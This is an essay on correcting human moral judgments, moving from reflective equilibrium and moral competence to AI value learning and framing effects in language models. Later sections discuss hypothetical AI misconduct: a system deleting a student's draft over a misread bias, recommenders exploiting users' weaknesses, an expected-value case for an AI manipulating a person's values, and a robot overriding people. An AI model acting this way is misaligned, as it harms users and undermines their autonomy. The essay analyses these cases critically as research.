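In *On some methods of ethics and linguistics*, first published in 1980, Daniels (1996) accepts that the main task of a theory of syntax may be to describe what a speaker knows. He argues that moral philosophers have a further task, because they must choose between competing moral conceptions, and they cannot settle that choice by describing the conception a person already has. He thinks the comparison with grammar encourages the false impression that philosophers who use reflective equilibrium have confused moral philosophy with moral anthropology, the study of what people happen to believe.

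Daniels distinguishes narrow from wide equilibrium. A narrow equilibrium consists of the considered judgments a person accepts at a given time and a set of principles that systematises them economically. A wide equilibrium also includes the background theories that support the arguments for those principles, with all three adjusted to fit together. For example, a man might think it worse to break a promise to a friend than to a stranger. In narrow equilibrium he might adopt the principle that obligations grow with closeness, and revise a few judgments that do not fit. In wide equilibrium he would also consider rival principles and ask what promises are for. If he concluded that they exist so that people can rely on each other without being close, he might give up his original judgment.

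According to Daniels, narrow equilibrium resembles the method of syntax, while choosing between moral conceptions in wide equilibrium is more like choosing between rival systems of deductive logic. A logician who has recorded which inferences people accept still has to decide which ones they ought to accept.

Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, replies that Daniels departs from Rawls's notion of equilibrium. Rawls treated both kinds of equilibrium as states of a person's sense of justice, and described the moral theorist as an observer of human psychology. Daniels drops the psychology from his definition of wide equilibrium and then concludes that the comparison with linguistics fails. The passages Mikhail quotes support his reading of Rawls. But they do not give much authority to a person's current competence, because Rawls also said that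 reflecting on all the plausible alternatives might radically change someone's sense of justice, and that moral philosophy is concerned with the equilibrium reached after this reflection.

Mikhail's better argument is that the same principles can both describe people's competence and be justified. Rawls thought his principles of justice described people's sense of justice, and that rational people would choose them if they did not know their own talents or social position. Mikhail points out that linguistics has no clear counterpart to this requirement of rational choice. If a set of principles passes both tests, each result supports the other. Rawls would have rejected a version of this imaginary choice that led to racial discrimination or religious intolerance, because he was surer that these are unjust than he was of any account of fair choosing. Still, if nobody under fair conditions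 would choose the principles that describe people's competence, Rawls would have described that competence without justifying the principles.

Mikhail also finds a more modest claim in Rawls's earliest work, that principles which accurately describe considered judgments are *presumptively* justified. These are the judgments of informed, impartial and calm people, so it is reasonable to trust them until someone gives a reason not to. On this view, competence counts as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a related view, that psychologists can show when moral judgments are unreliable, as engineers can show when an instrument is faulty. But removing performance errors only corrects how the instrument is read. A thermometer read at eye level and in good light may still be two degrees out, and reading it more carefully will not reveal this.

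### Evolved intuitions

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, gives a reason to suspect that moral competence itself is unreliable. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could be violent only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. In Singer's view, they evolved an immediate emotional response to such acts. Diverting a vehicle with a switch has been possible for only a century or two, so the thought of it does not provoke the same response. Singer thinks it has no moral importance whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. He concludes that there is probably no morally relevant difference between the switch and footbridge cases, and no point in looking for a principle that justifies judging them differently.

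Singer calls it a fallacy to infer what is right from evolution. He argues that evolution can explain why people have an intuition whether or not it is correct. Showing that everybody has the same intuitions would not show that they are correct, since a common evolutionary heritage would produce that result anyway. This is awkward for Mikhail and Mahlmann, because better evidence that moral competence is innate and universal makes it easier to explain that competence without supposing that it is correct.

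Singer also rejects the comparison between moral theories and scientific ones. A scientist cannot discard an observation without explaining what went wrong in making it. A normative theory, however, is about what we ought to do, not why we think as we do. Many people's views on suicide and euthanasia, for example, may come from centuries of Christian teaching that they no longer believe. A theory could reject all our ordinary intuitions and still be the best one. Singer does not object to wide reflective equilibrium if it allows this, but he thinks it then becomes close to vacuous, because the judgments a theory has to match are so changeable that they hardly constrain it.

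Singer's explanation of the trolley verdicts covers only part of the competence that Mikhail describes. An aversion to hands-on violence cannot explain why people judge Ned and Oscar differently, since both men only throw a switch. Singer would need another evolutionary explanation for people's reluctance to use someone as a means.

A more general problem is that Singer has to keep some intuitions himself, such as the judgment that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, which he suggests is a rational intuition. He doubts that it evolved, because natural selection gave people no general concern for strangers. But people did evolve to care about some other lives, and they can count. Extending that concern to strangers takes reasoning, and so does deriving a general rule against using people as means from an aversion to pushing them. If an evolved starting point discredits the rule, it should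 also discredit the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Singer admits that it is hard even to say in what sense a moral judgment can have a rational basis. So an evolutionary explanation of an intuition is a reason to check it against other considerations, but a weak reason to ignore it altogether.

### A preference for one's own group

Singer's account of evolution raises the especially troubling possibility that moral competence includes a preference for one's own group. Natural selection favoured people who loved their relatives in proportion to how closely related they were, and competition between small groups may have favoured loyalty to the group. Suppose Marta's competence includes this preference. She sits on a committee that allocates emergency housing, and her unconscious principles give the needs of families from her own ethnic group one and a half times the weight of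 other families' needs.

The researchers give her 20 pairs of families. In each pair, the outsiders' need is 6 on an agreed scale and her own group's family has a need of 5. Her competence raises the 5 to 7.5, so it favours her own group every time. She chooses her own group's family in 14 pairs. In the other six she chooses the outsiders because a photograph of their children has upset her. The researchers know that photographs of children also distort her answers to unrelated questions, so they have good independent evidence that something interfered with her judgment.

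Marta believes that only need should matter in allocating housing. She reached this view by asking what she would want if her family were the outsiders, and she still holds it after hearing the best arguments for loyalty to one's group. She does not notice that her verdicts follow a different principle. If the researchers correct her six performance errors, she will choose her own group in all 20 pairs. Her verdicts will then be consistent, but she would reject all 20 of them on reflection, up from 14 before the correction.

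Rawls's conditions for considered judgments would not exclude the 14 judgments that favour Marta's group, because she is calm and confident in them, knows the facts, and gains nothing from them. Knight points out in the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium* that someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly can still be confident in a grossly mistaken judgment. Some philosophers would therefore exclude unjustified beliefs from the start. Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reply that people can work out which beliefs are justified only during reflection.

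Mahlmann would probably deny that Marta's competence contains this preference. In *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* he argues that considered judgments follow principles of equal treatment, altruism and respect, and that morality is not a way of profiting from cooperation within a group. He thinks the major historical disputes about justice were mostly about who counted as an equal. People who denied women full rights, for example, did so because they thought women were deficient. On this account, Marta must have some false belief about outsiders, and correcting it would bring her judgments into line with the principle of equality she already has.

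This is a plausible account of many prejudices, and researchers could test it by correcting Marta's beliefs about the outsiders and seeing whether her preference went away. But someone can accept that outsiders are equal in every respect and still think that she owes more to her own people. Mahlmann's evidence also depends on which judgments he admits. He asks whether a theory should be based on the views of a misogynist racist or those of a Black Lives Matter activist, and answers that it should use judgments not skewed by interest or passion. If the theorist counts loyalty to a group as a passion, this filter favors one side of the dispute, as the requirement of impartiality does.

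*The Nature of Morals* (Carchidi 2019) argues instead that reflection gives people better access to the competence they already have. Its example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The commission that drafted the declaration had 18 members from countries as different as the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Lebanon, and its staff studied the world's constitutions and rights documents. Carchidi argues that when people from different moral traditions reach agreement in this way, they come closer to the innate core of morality. On this view, Marta's rejection of her preference would express her competence more deeply than the preference does.

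The drafters' agreement is some evidence that people from different cultures share moral principles. But the drafters also had the recent war in common, and they set aside the question of what human rights are based on so that they could finish before the Cold War made agreement impossible. Carchidi himself says that innate principles do not fully explain the declaration. He also holds that every existing moral system has a basis in the same innate principles, and this must include systems that accepted slavery. If moral competence allows both slavery and human rights, something else has to explain why agreement on human rights is an improvement.

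His reply also makes it harder to say what competence is. If competence includes whatever a person would accept after enough reflection, researchers cannot discover it from her current judgments, even after removing the effects of fatigue and wording. Reflection can also give people new principles, as Rawls allowed when he said it might transform someone's sense of justice. Marta's belief that only need matters could be such a principle.

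Rawls's test of rational choice would count against Marta's preference more directly. People who did not know which group they belonged to would have reason to reject a rule that lets committee members favour their own group, since they might belong to a group with nobody on the committee. But this argument would be just as good if everyone's competence, including Marta's, favoured their own group.

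### Three targets of correction

Correcting Marta's moral judgments could mean bringing them into line with her competence, with her reflective equilibrium, or with the moral truth. All three corrections would fix the mistake of the tired woman who missed the word "trivial" and excused a broken promise. In other cases they give different results. The last column of the table assumes that morality requires people to treat ethnic groups equally.

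| | Competence | Wide reflective equilibrium | Moral truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tired woman excuses someone who broke a serious promise for a trivial reason | The act was wrong | The act was wrong | The act was wrong |
| Marta chooses between two families | House the family from her own group | House the outsiders | House the outsiders |
| A man has confident far-right opinions and faint egalitarian sympathies | May favour equal treatment | May favour his own group | Treat the groups equally |
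| A woman's values leave open whether to kill one person to save five | No verdict | May go either way | May have a definite answer |

Narrow reflective equilibrium would usually be close to competence, since it changes a person's judgments only to smooth out irregularities. Anyone who recommends "reflective equilibrium" as the target therefore has to say which kind they mean. In the narrow kind, Marta could still house her own group and justify it with a principle of loyalty.

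One advantage of correcting Marta towards her wide equilibrium rather than her competence is that she would endorse the result. But we can only predict her equilibrium, because she has not completed the process that would lead to it. She may also have more than one possible equilibrium, since the order in which philosophers judged cases affected which principles they accepted. Her competence is a fact about her as she is now, and researchers could in principle discover it without arguing with her.

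Philosophers disagree about whether the moral truth is a separate target. On Rawls's later view, as Singer describes it, people construct principles from their conception of themselves and their society rather than discover moral truths. Someone with this view would see little difference between the last two columns, and would have to accept that different societies might construct different principles. Someone who believes in an independent moral truth can say that even a person in perfect equilibrium is mistaken. Singer's view that a sound theory could reject all of our common intuitions is easiest to understand if there is such a truth.

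The man in the third row is adapted from Knight's example of someone with far-right commitments who can still see some appeal in equality and liberty. Since considered judgments have to be confident, the man's egalitarian sympathies may never enter the process, and he may reach a coherent far-right position that he fully endorses. Those sympathies may nevertheless come from principles in his competence that his political opinions usually override. Correcting him towards his competence would then improve his judgments, whereas the same correction makes Marta's worse. Psychologists could describe both competences in full without learning which of the two people they should correct.

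## Correcting human judgments in AI value learning

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, judgments or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers have to decide whose judgments to correct, and how. A system that accepts every answer as given will learn the effects of wording and mood along with people's values. If it corrects some answers, its designers need a rule for telling which ones are mistakes.

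### One set of choices, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person values it. The planner turns those values into actions, and includes the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees the behaviour but not the reward function or the planner.

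Suppose Ana always chooses the certain program in the disease problem when the question uses the word "saved", and the gamble when it uses the word "die". The table gives three explanations of her choices, adapted from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

| What Ana values | How she acts on it | What an AI acting for her would choose |
|---|---|---|
| The certain program when she reads "saved", the gamble when she reads "die" | She picks what she values most | Whatever she would choose under the same wording |
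| Neither program more than the other | She picks the certain program on reading "saved" and the gamble on reading "die", whatever her values | Either program |
| The gamble when she reads "saved", the certain program when she reads "die" | She picks what she values least | The opposite of what she would choose |

All three explanations predict every choice Ana made, but an AI system would treat her very differently depending on which it adopted. Two more sensible explanations also fit. She may value the certain program and become reckless when she reads "die", or she may value the gamble and become too cautious when she reads "saved". A defender of moral competence wants to know which of these is true but cannot tell from Ana's answers.

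More observations of a person's behaviour would not help an AI infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can already predict what the person would do in every possible situation. Any values are still compatible with that behaviour, because for any values there is a planner (a way of turning values into choices) that produces it. If the AI assumes nothing about how people choose, then whatever it does, the person might have values by which its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

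Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running a full explanation of Ana's behaviour reproduces the behaviour, so no full explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that predicts what she does. The three explanations in the table are hardly any longer than that program, because each just adds an instruction such as "she values whatever this program outputs".

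A sensible explanation has to contain more information because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include its size for each product. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer.

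Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its reverse. Someone who wants people to die, but always does the opposite of what would achieve it, behaves exactly like someone who wants to save lives and is good at it. A program describing the first person is only about two minus signs longer than a program describing the second.

To get any further, the AI system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as acting sensibly. Observation alone cannot supply them. People rely on such assumptions constantly. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Linguists also make such assumptions when they treat digit-repetition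 tests as evidence about memory, since they assume that people are trying to repeat the digits.

Every correction depends on an assumption, but some assumptions are much safer than others, so the result does not make all corrections equally arbitrary. Nobody disputes the assumption about digits, while people disagree about whether the word "kill" distracts readers or reminds them of something important.

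Looking inside a person's head might help to separate their values from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident play that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether it calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But they would have to trust that a variable called "cards" really represented the cards, and brains have no such labels. A neuroscientist who sees a region become active when people reject the push still has to decide whether the activity represents a value or a disturbance.

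### Modelling people's mistakes

Algorithms for inferring values usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose an option more often the better it is by their own values, and otherwise err at random. Owain Evans and colleagues (2016) also allowed for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Their algorithms inferred a person's preferences and bias together, but the programmer had to know in advance which kind of bias to look for.

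An AI system that misidentifies a person's bias can do a lot of damage. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI system that instead attributed the delay to a bias toward short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

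Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated agents moving around a grid towards rewards, some of them overconfident, some too cautious and some short-sighted, and trained a neural network to imitate how each agent planned. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the AI already knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks, or that the agent plans almost optimally. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss in performance was much larger than the improvement from learning the bias.

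Moral cases in which everyone agrees that someone made a mistake could be used in the same way as tasks where the AI already knows what the agent wants. The tired woman who missed the word "trivial" is one example. An AI system could learn from cases like hers how tiredness affects judgment, and then correct for it elsewhere. This would not help with the disease problem, because nobody has a set of similar cases in which the right answer is known.

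We cannot model human bias perfectly, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred values. They had to construct that case artificially, by altering people's behaviour at exactly the points the AI observes. Under an additional assumption, they also proved that the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant multiple of the error in the model. The assumption is roughly that an option never becomes less popular as its value rises. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Experiments with simulated biases, and with people playing a game about landing a spacecraft, supported this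 second result.

But Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single correct set of values, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They measure error as the difference between how the model and the real person would act given the person's true values. Suppose that Ana values the certain program and the word "die" misleads her. A model in which she values the gamble and "saved" misleads her predicts all her choices, yet it has a large error by this measure. Only someone who already knew her values could detect that error.

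Gorman and Armstrong worry about what an AI system could do with an accurate model of human bias. They simulated a service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. The chance that a user watched the whole video depended on how well it suited their preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, suited their weaknesses. Users finished 77% of the videos chosen by a system that knew their preferences and weaknesses, and 46% of those chosen by a system that always picked the video they would like best. But the first system's choices left users worse off than if they had done something else, while the second system's choices benefited them.

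Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. This result is partly due to the design of their simulation, in which the harmful systems were designed to get videos watched, not to help anyone. Still, if a company teaches its system how strongly the word "saved" influences people's judgments so that it can correct for the effect, the system also learns how to influence those judgments.

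More recent work tries to infer further values from those an AI already knows. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people value many things their behaviour never reveals, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom. Other people can predict this because they know that nearly everyone cares about their health. An AI could likewise infer that Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination, values it because she values not having flu.

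This method could help locate mistakes. If a man condemns an act only because he wrongly believes that it harms someone, the mistake is in his belief, and his more basic value can stay as it is. But the method assumes that people's values fit together sensibly, which is itself a normative assumption. It also cannot settle Ana's case, because wanting to save lives for certain and wanting to avoid certain deaths are both ordinary basic values.

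### The same kidney patients ten times

Researchers who want an AI system to reflect people's moral views often show them pairs of options, such as two patients who need the same kidney, and fit a model to their choices. They almost always ask each person only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking once is enough by questioning 30 people in one study and 82 in another, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of fictional patients, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

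Nearly everyone agreed on three of the six pairs. In one of these, one patient would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain five years and had none. In the larger study, people chose the same patient in these easy pairs at least 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided people, they chose their usual patient 86 to 88% of the time. Across both studies, about 10 to 18% of answers to the divisive pairs differed from the person's usual answer.

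People varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points on a scale where 50% is chance. In the larger study, two random answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time on average.

Inattention explains little of this. Accidental clicks on the wrong patient should be about as common in easy choices as in hard ones, but people almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs. They changed their answers more often on pairs that they found difficult and took longer to decide. In the larger study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. If the changes came from slips, people did not notice them even when prompted to check.

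Noisy rationality explains the pattern better, since it predicts that people will waver most when two options are nearly equal by their own values. An AI system that copied the wrong answer in such a case would lose little by the person's own standards, but the error might matter a great deal to the patients.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and found that models from different sessions made significantly different predictions. An AI that learned from someone's answers on Monday might therefore allocate kidneys differently from one that learned from their answers on Thursday. Asking the same questions in several sessions would reduce this problem with modest extra effort, at least for people who have a stable view.

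### Five ways to treat conflicting judgments

Suppose that Ana's answers also vary from day to day. She chooses the certain program 72% of the time when the question uses the word "saved" and 22% of the time when it uses "die", the same rates as in Tversky and Kahneman's two groups of students. An AI system has to work out how strongly she favours the certain program. The table sets out five policies.

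| Policy | What it assumes | Ana's inferred support for the certain program |
|---|---|---|
| Copy her judgments | Each judgment already expresses what she values | 72% or 22%, depending on the wording |
| Average out the noise | Her errors have no consistent direction | 47% |
| Model a bias and subtract it | The designers know what an undisturbed answer looks like | 72%, 46% or 22% |
| Ask her which judgment stands | Her considered answer does not depend on how the AI asks | Whatever she decides |
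| Stay uncertain | The true explanation is on the AI's list and has a sensible probability | A range of possibilities |

An advantage of copying Ana's judgments is that nobody has to decide which ones are mistakes. But whoever writes the questions then influences what the system learns. A ministry that preferred the gamble could get support for it by using "die" in every question.

Averaging works well for the kidney patients if people's answers vary randomly around a stable view. For Ana, averaging gives 47%, assuming she encounters both wordings equally often. That would make her close to indifferent, but she appears to have a clear preference under each wording.

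When designers subtract a bias from a person's judgments, the result depends on which judgment they treat as undistorted. Suppose a person's support for an option is 72% when its outcomes are described as people "saved" and 22% when they are described as people who "die". If only "die" distorts her judgment, her real support is 72%. If only "saved" does, it is 22%. If the two wordings distort her judgment equally in opposite directions, the usual noisy-rationality model gives 46%. All three models fit her answers equally well. Correcting for tiredness this way is much safer, because almost everyone agrees that the rested answer is the undistorted one.

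Asking Ana respects her more than any calculation about her. It also gives the designers less control over the decision, though they still choose how the AI asks. In experiments on the Allais lotteries, some people on each side switched after reading an argument against their choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite similar evidence against relying on people's assessments of their own rationality, which depend on their history and on how someone presents the question. If Ana's answer depended on which program's case she heard last, the AI would at least learn that she has no settled view.

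An uncertain system assigns a probability to each of several explanations of Ana's choices. It can then look for an action that is acceptable under all of them, or ask for more information when the stakes are high. Armstrong and Mindermann favour staying close to agnostic in some settings, because an AI with a wrong model of a person can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. But there may be no compromise, since a health agency has to choose one of the two programs.

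Uncertainty about a person's values can also give an AI a reason to manipulate them, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann compare to Pascal's wager. Suppose an AI can manipulate Ana into wanting something very easy to provide, and it assigns a 1% probability to whatever she wants afterward being what she truly values. Leaving her alone is worth 50 points by her ordinary values. Manipulating her is worth 49 points by those values, but 200 by the manufactured ones. The expected score for manipulation is 0.99 × 49 + 0.01 × 200, or about 50.5, which is higher than the 50 for leaving her alone. The designers can prevent this by ruling out manipulation or by refusing to count manufactured wants, but either step is another normative assumption.

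### Ignorance, confusion and partiality

Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the kidney study, and the philosopher Joshua August Skorburg have proposed correcting judgments according to what caused them. Their 2021 article also uses kidney allocation as its test case. They want AI to help people avoid moral mistakes caused by ignorance, confusion and partiality.

This proposal is attractive because designers can often detect these causes without knowing the right verdict. The system can tell a doctor how many years each patient would gain if the doctor does not know, explain a probability that someone has misunderstood, and hide patients' names and ethnic groups to guard against partiality. Hiding them would have changed the decisions of Marta, the committee member whose unconscious principles favour her own group. She would have had to decide on the families' needs alone, as she believes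 she should. The result is closer to what she would endorse on reflection than to what her competence implies, so a designer who adopts the proposal has already chosen reflective endorsement over competence as the target.

Partiality is the hardest of the three to identify. The features in Boerstler and colleagues' smaller study included how much alcohol a patient drank before the diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. Someone who gives a heavy drinker lower priority may be prejudiced against drinkers, or may believe that people should bear the consequences of their choices. Removing the feature would mean taking a side in the moral dispute over whether drinking should count.

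The proposal would also not correct Ana's inconsistency if she already knows that both wordings describe the same programs and has nothing to gain from either.

### Overruling people for their own good

An AI system that corrects people's judgments might act against their stated wishes. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who wants to smoke only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help them to smoke. Telling them the facts is an obvious first step, but it does not settle what the AI should do if they remain unconvinced.

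Earlier work had argued that a robot serving people's preferences should not blindly obey someone irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann go further, arguing that a robot that served those preferences best would take control away from that person. They formally define overriding someone as putting them in a situation where they act badly by the standard of their own values. This covers manipulative advertising, which makes people buy things they do not want. Oddly, merely failing to make a person perfectly rational would also count as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination, which is a serious omission because many people would rather make their own mistakes than have a machine prevent them.

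Companies have to settle this in practice. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, introduces a new version of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

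The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its guidance around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The spec also explains how a model should use earlier conversations to work out what someone wants.

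In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society. It said that it values people's autonomy and that doing so would have the company settle moral questions for everyone. This is a reasonable argument against correcting Ana's judgment without her knowledge, but it is compatible with telling her that she chose differently last week, when the question said "saved", and leaving the decision to her.

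The policy is less helpful when the instructions and the values conflict in ways nobody foresaw. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and do not teach the model how to handle difficult cases. He also finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

### Language models as moral judges

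People already ask language models for moral advice, and a model would need to be more consistent than they are to help them correct their judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 personal conflicts that people had posted to a Reddit forum for strangers to judge. When they made small edits to the stories, such as changing the weather, 7.5% of verdicts changed. But verdicts also changed 4 to 13% of the time when the models judged an unedited story again, so the changes after the edits may have been only noise.

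When the researchers retold a story from a different point of view, keeping the same conflict, 24.3% of verdicts changed. This is well above the noise, so it is a framing effect if point of view is morally irrelevant. It may not be entirely irrelevant, since how a narrator tells a story can be evidence of how they behaved. Changing the instructions mattered even more. Two prompts that both asked for a structured verdict produced the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers added a third prompt that gave the story without instructions, all three verdicts matched in 35.7% of cases.

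To isolate the effect of wording, Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that people "should" do something or that they "should not". Four small models apparently endorsed the act 24% of the time under "should", but rejected the prohibition 77% of the time under "should not". Rejecting a prohibition does not imply endorsing the act, which may be merely permissible. People who read a sample of the responses found that the agree-or-disagree measure overstated endorsement by 38%, but that the instability was real. Most of the larger commercial models were steadier. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not reduce the effect, so it was a bias that more samples would not have averaged out.

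In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that 28.6% of decisions changed on average when the framing of a case changed but its facts did not. Their main tests used three fairly small models. They also measured how often mere paraphrases changed the decision, which shows that the average mixes different things:

| What changed | Decisions that changed | Decisions that changed after a paraphrase |
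|---|---|---|
| The values that the story emphasised | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Emphasis on short-term or long-term results | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| How vividly the options were described | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid descriptions had no more effect than a paraphrase. The large effect of emphasising values is harder to interpret because, in one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably think these describe different posts.

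A model's moral judgments should respond to some changes in a story. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details that many people consider morally relevant, such as that the person in danger is a family member. Most of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people they surveyed also shifted, but they responded most to family ties, while the models on average responded most to explicit benefits. Training a model to ignore every change in a story would remove these responses along with the framing effects.

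Greater consistency does not guarantee better judgment either. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs. Training rewarded the arguments it judged better and did not reward consistency. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after.

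Other results were worse or no better. The model accepted the framing of a user's question in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%, and the rate also rose when a larger model scored the same answers. The model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, on one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

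Putting four well-chosen example answers in the prompt, without any training, produced an even more consistent model. The order of the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, but it accepted the user's framing 29% of the time. A model like this might recommend the same program to Ana whichever one she listed first, yet never question her description of the certain program as letting 400 people die.
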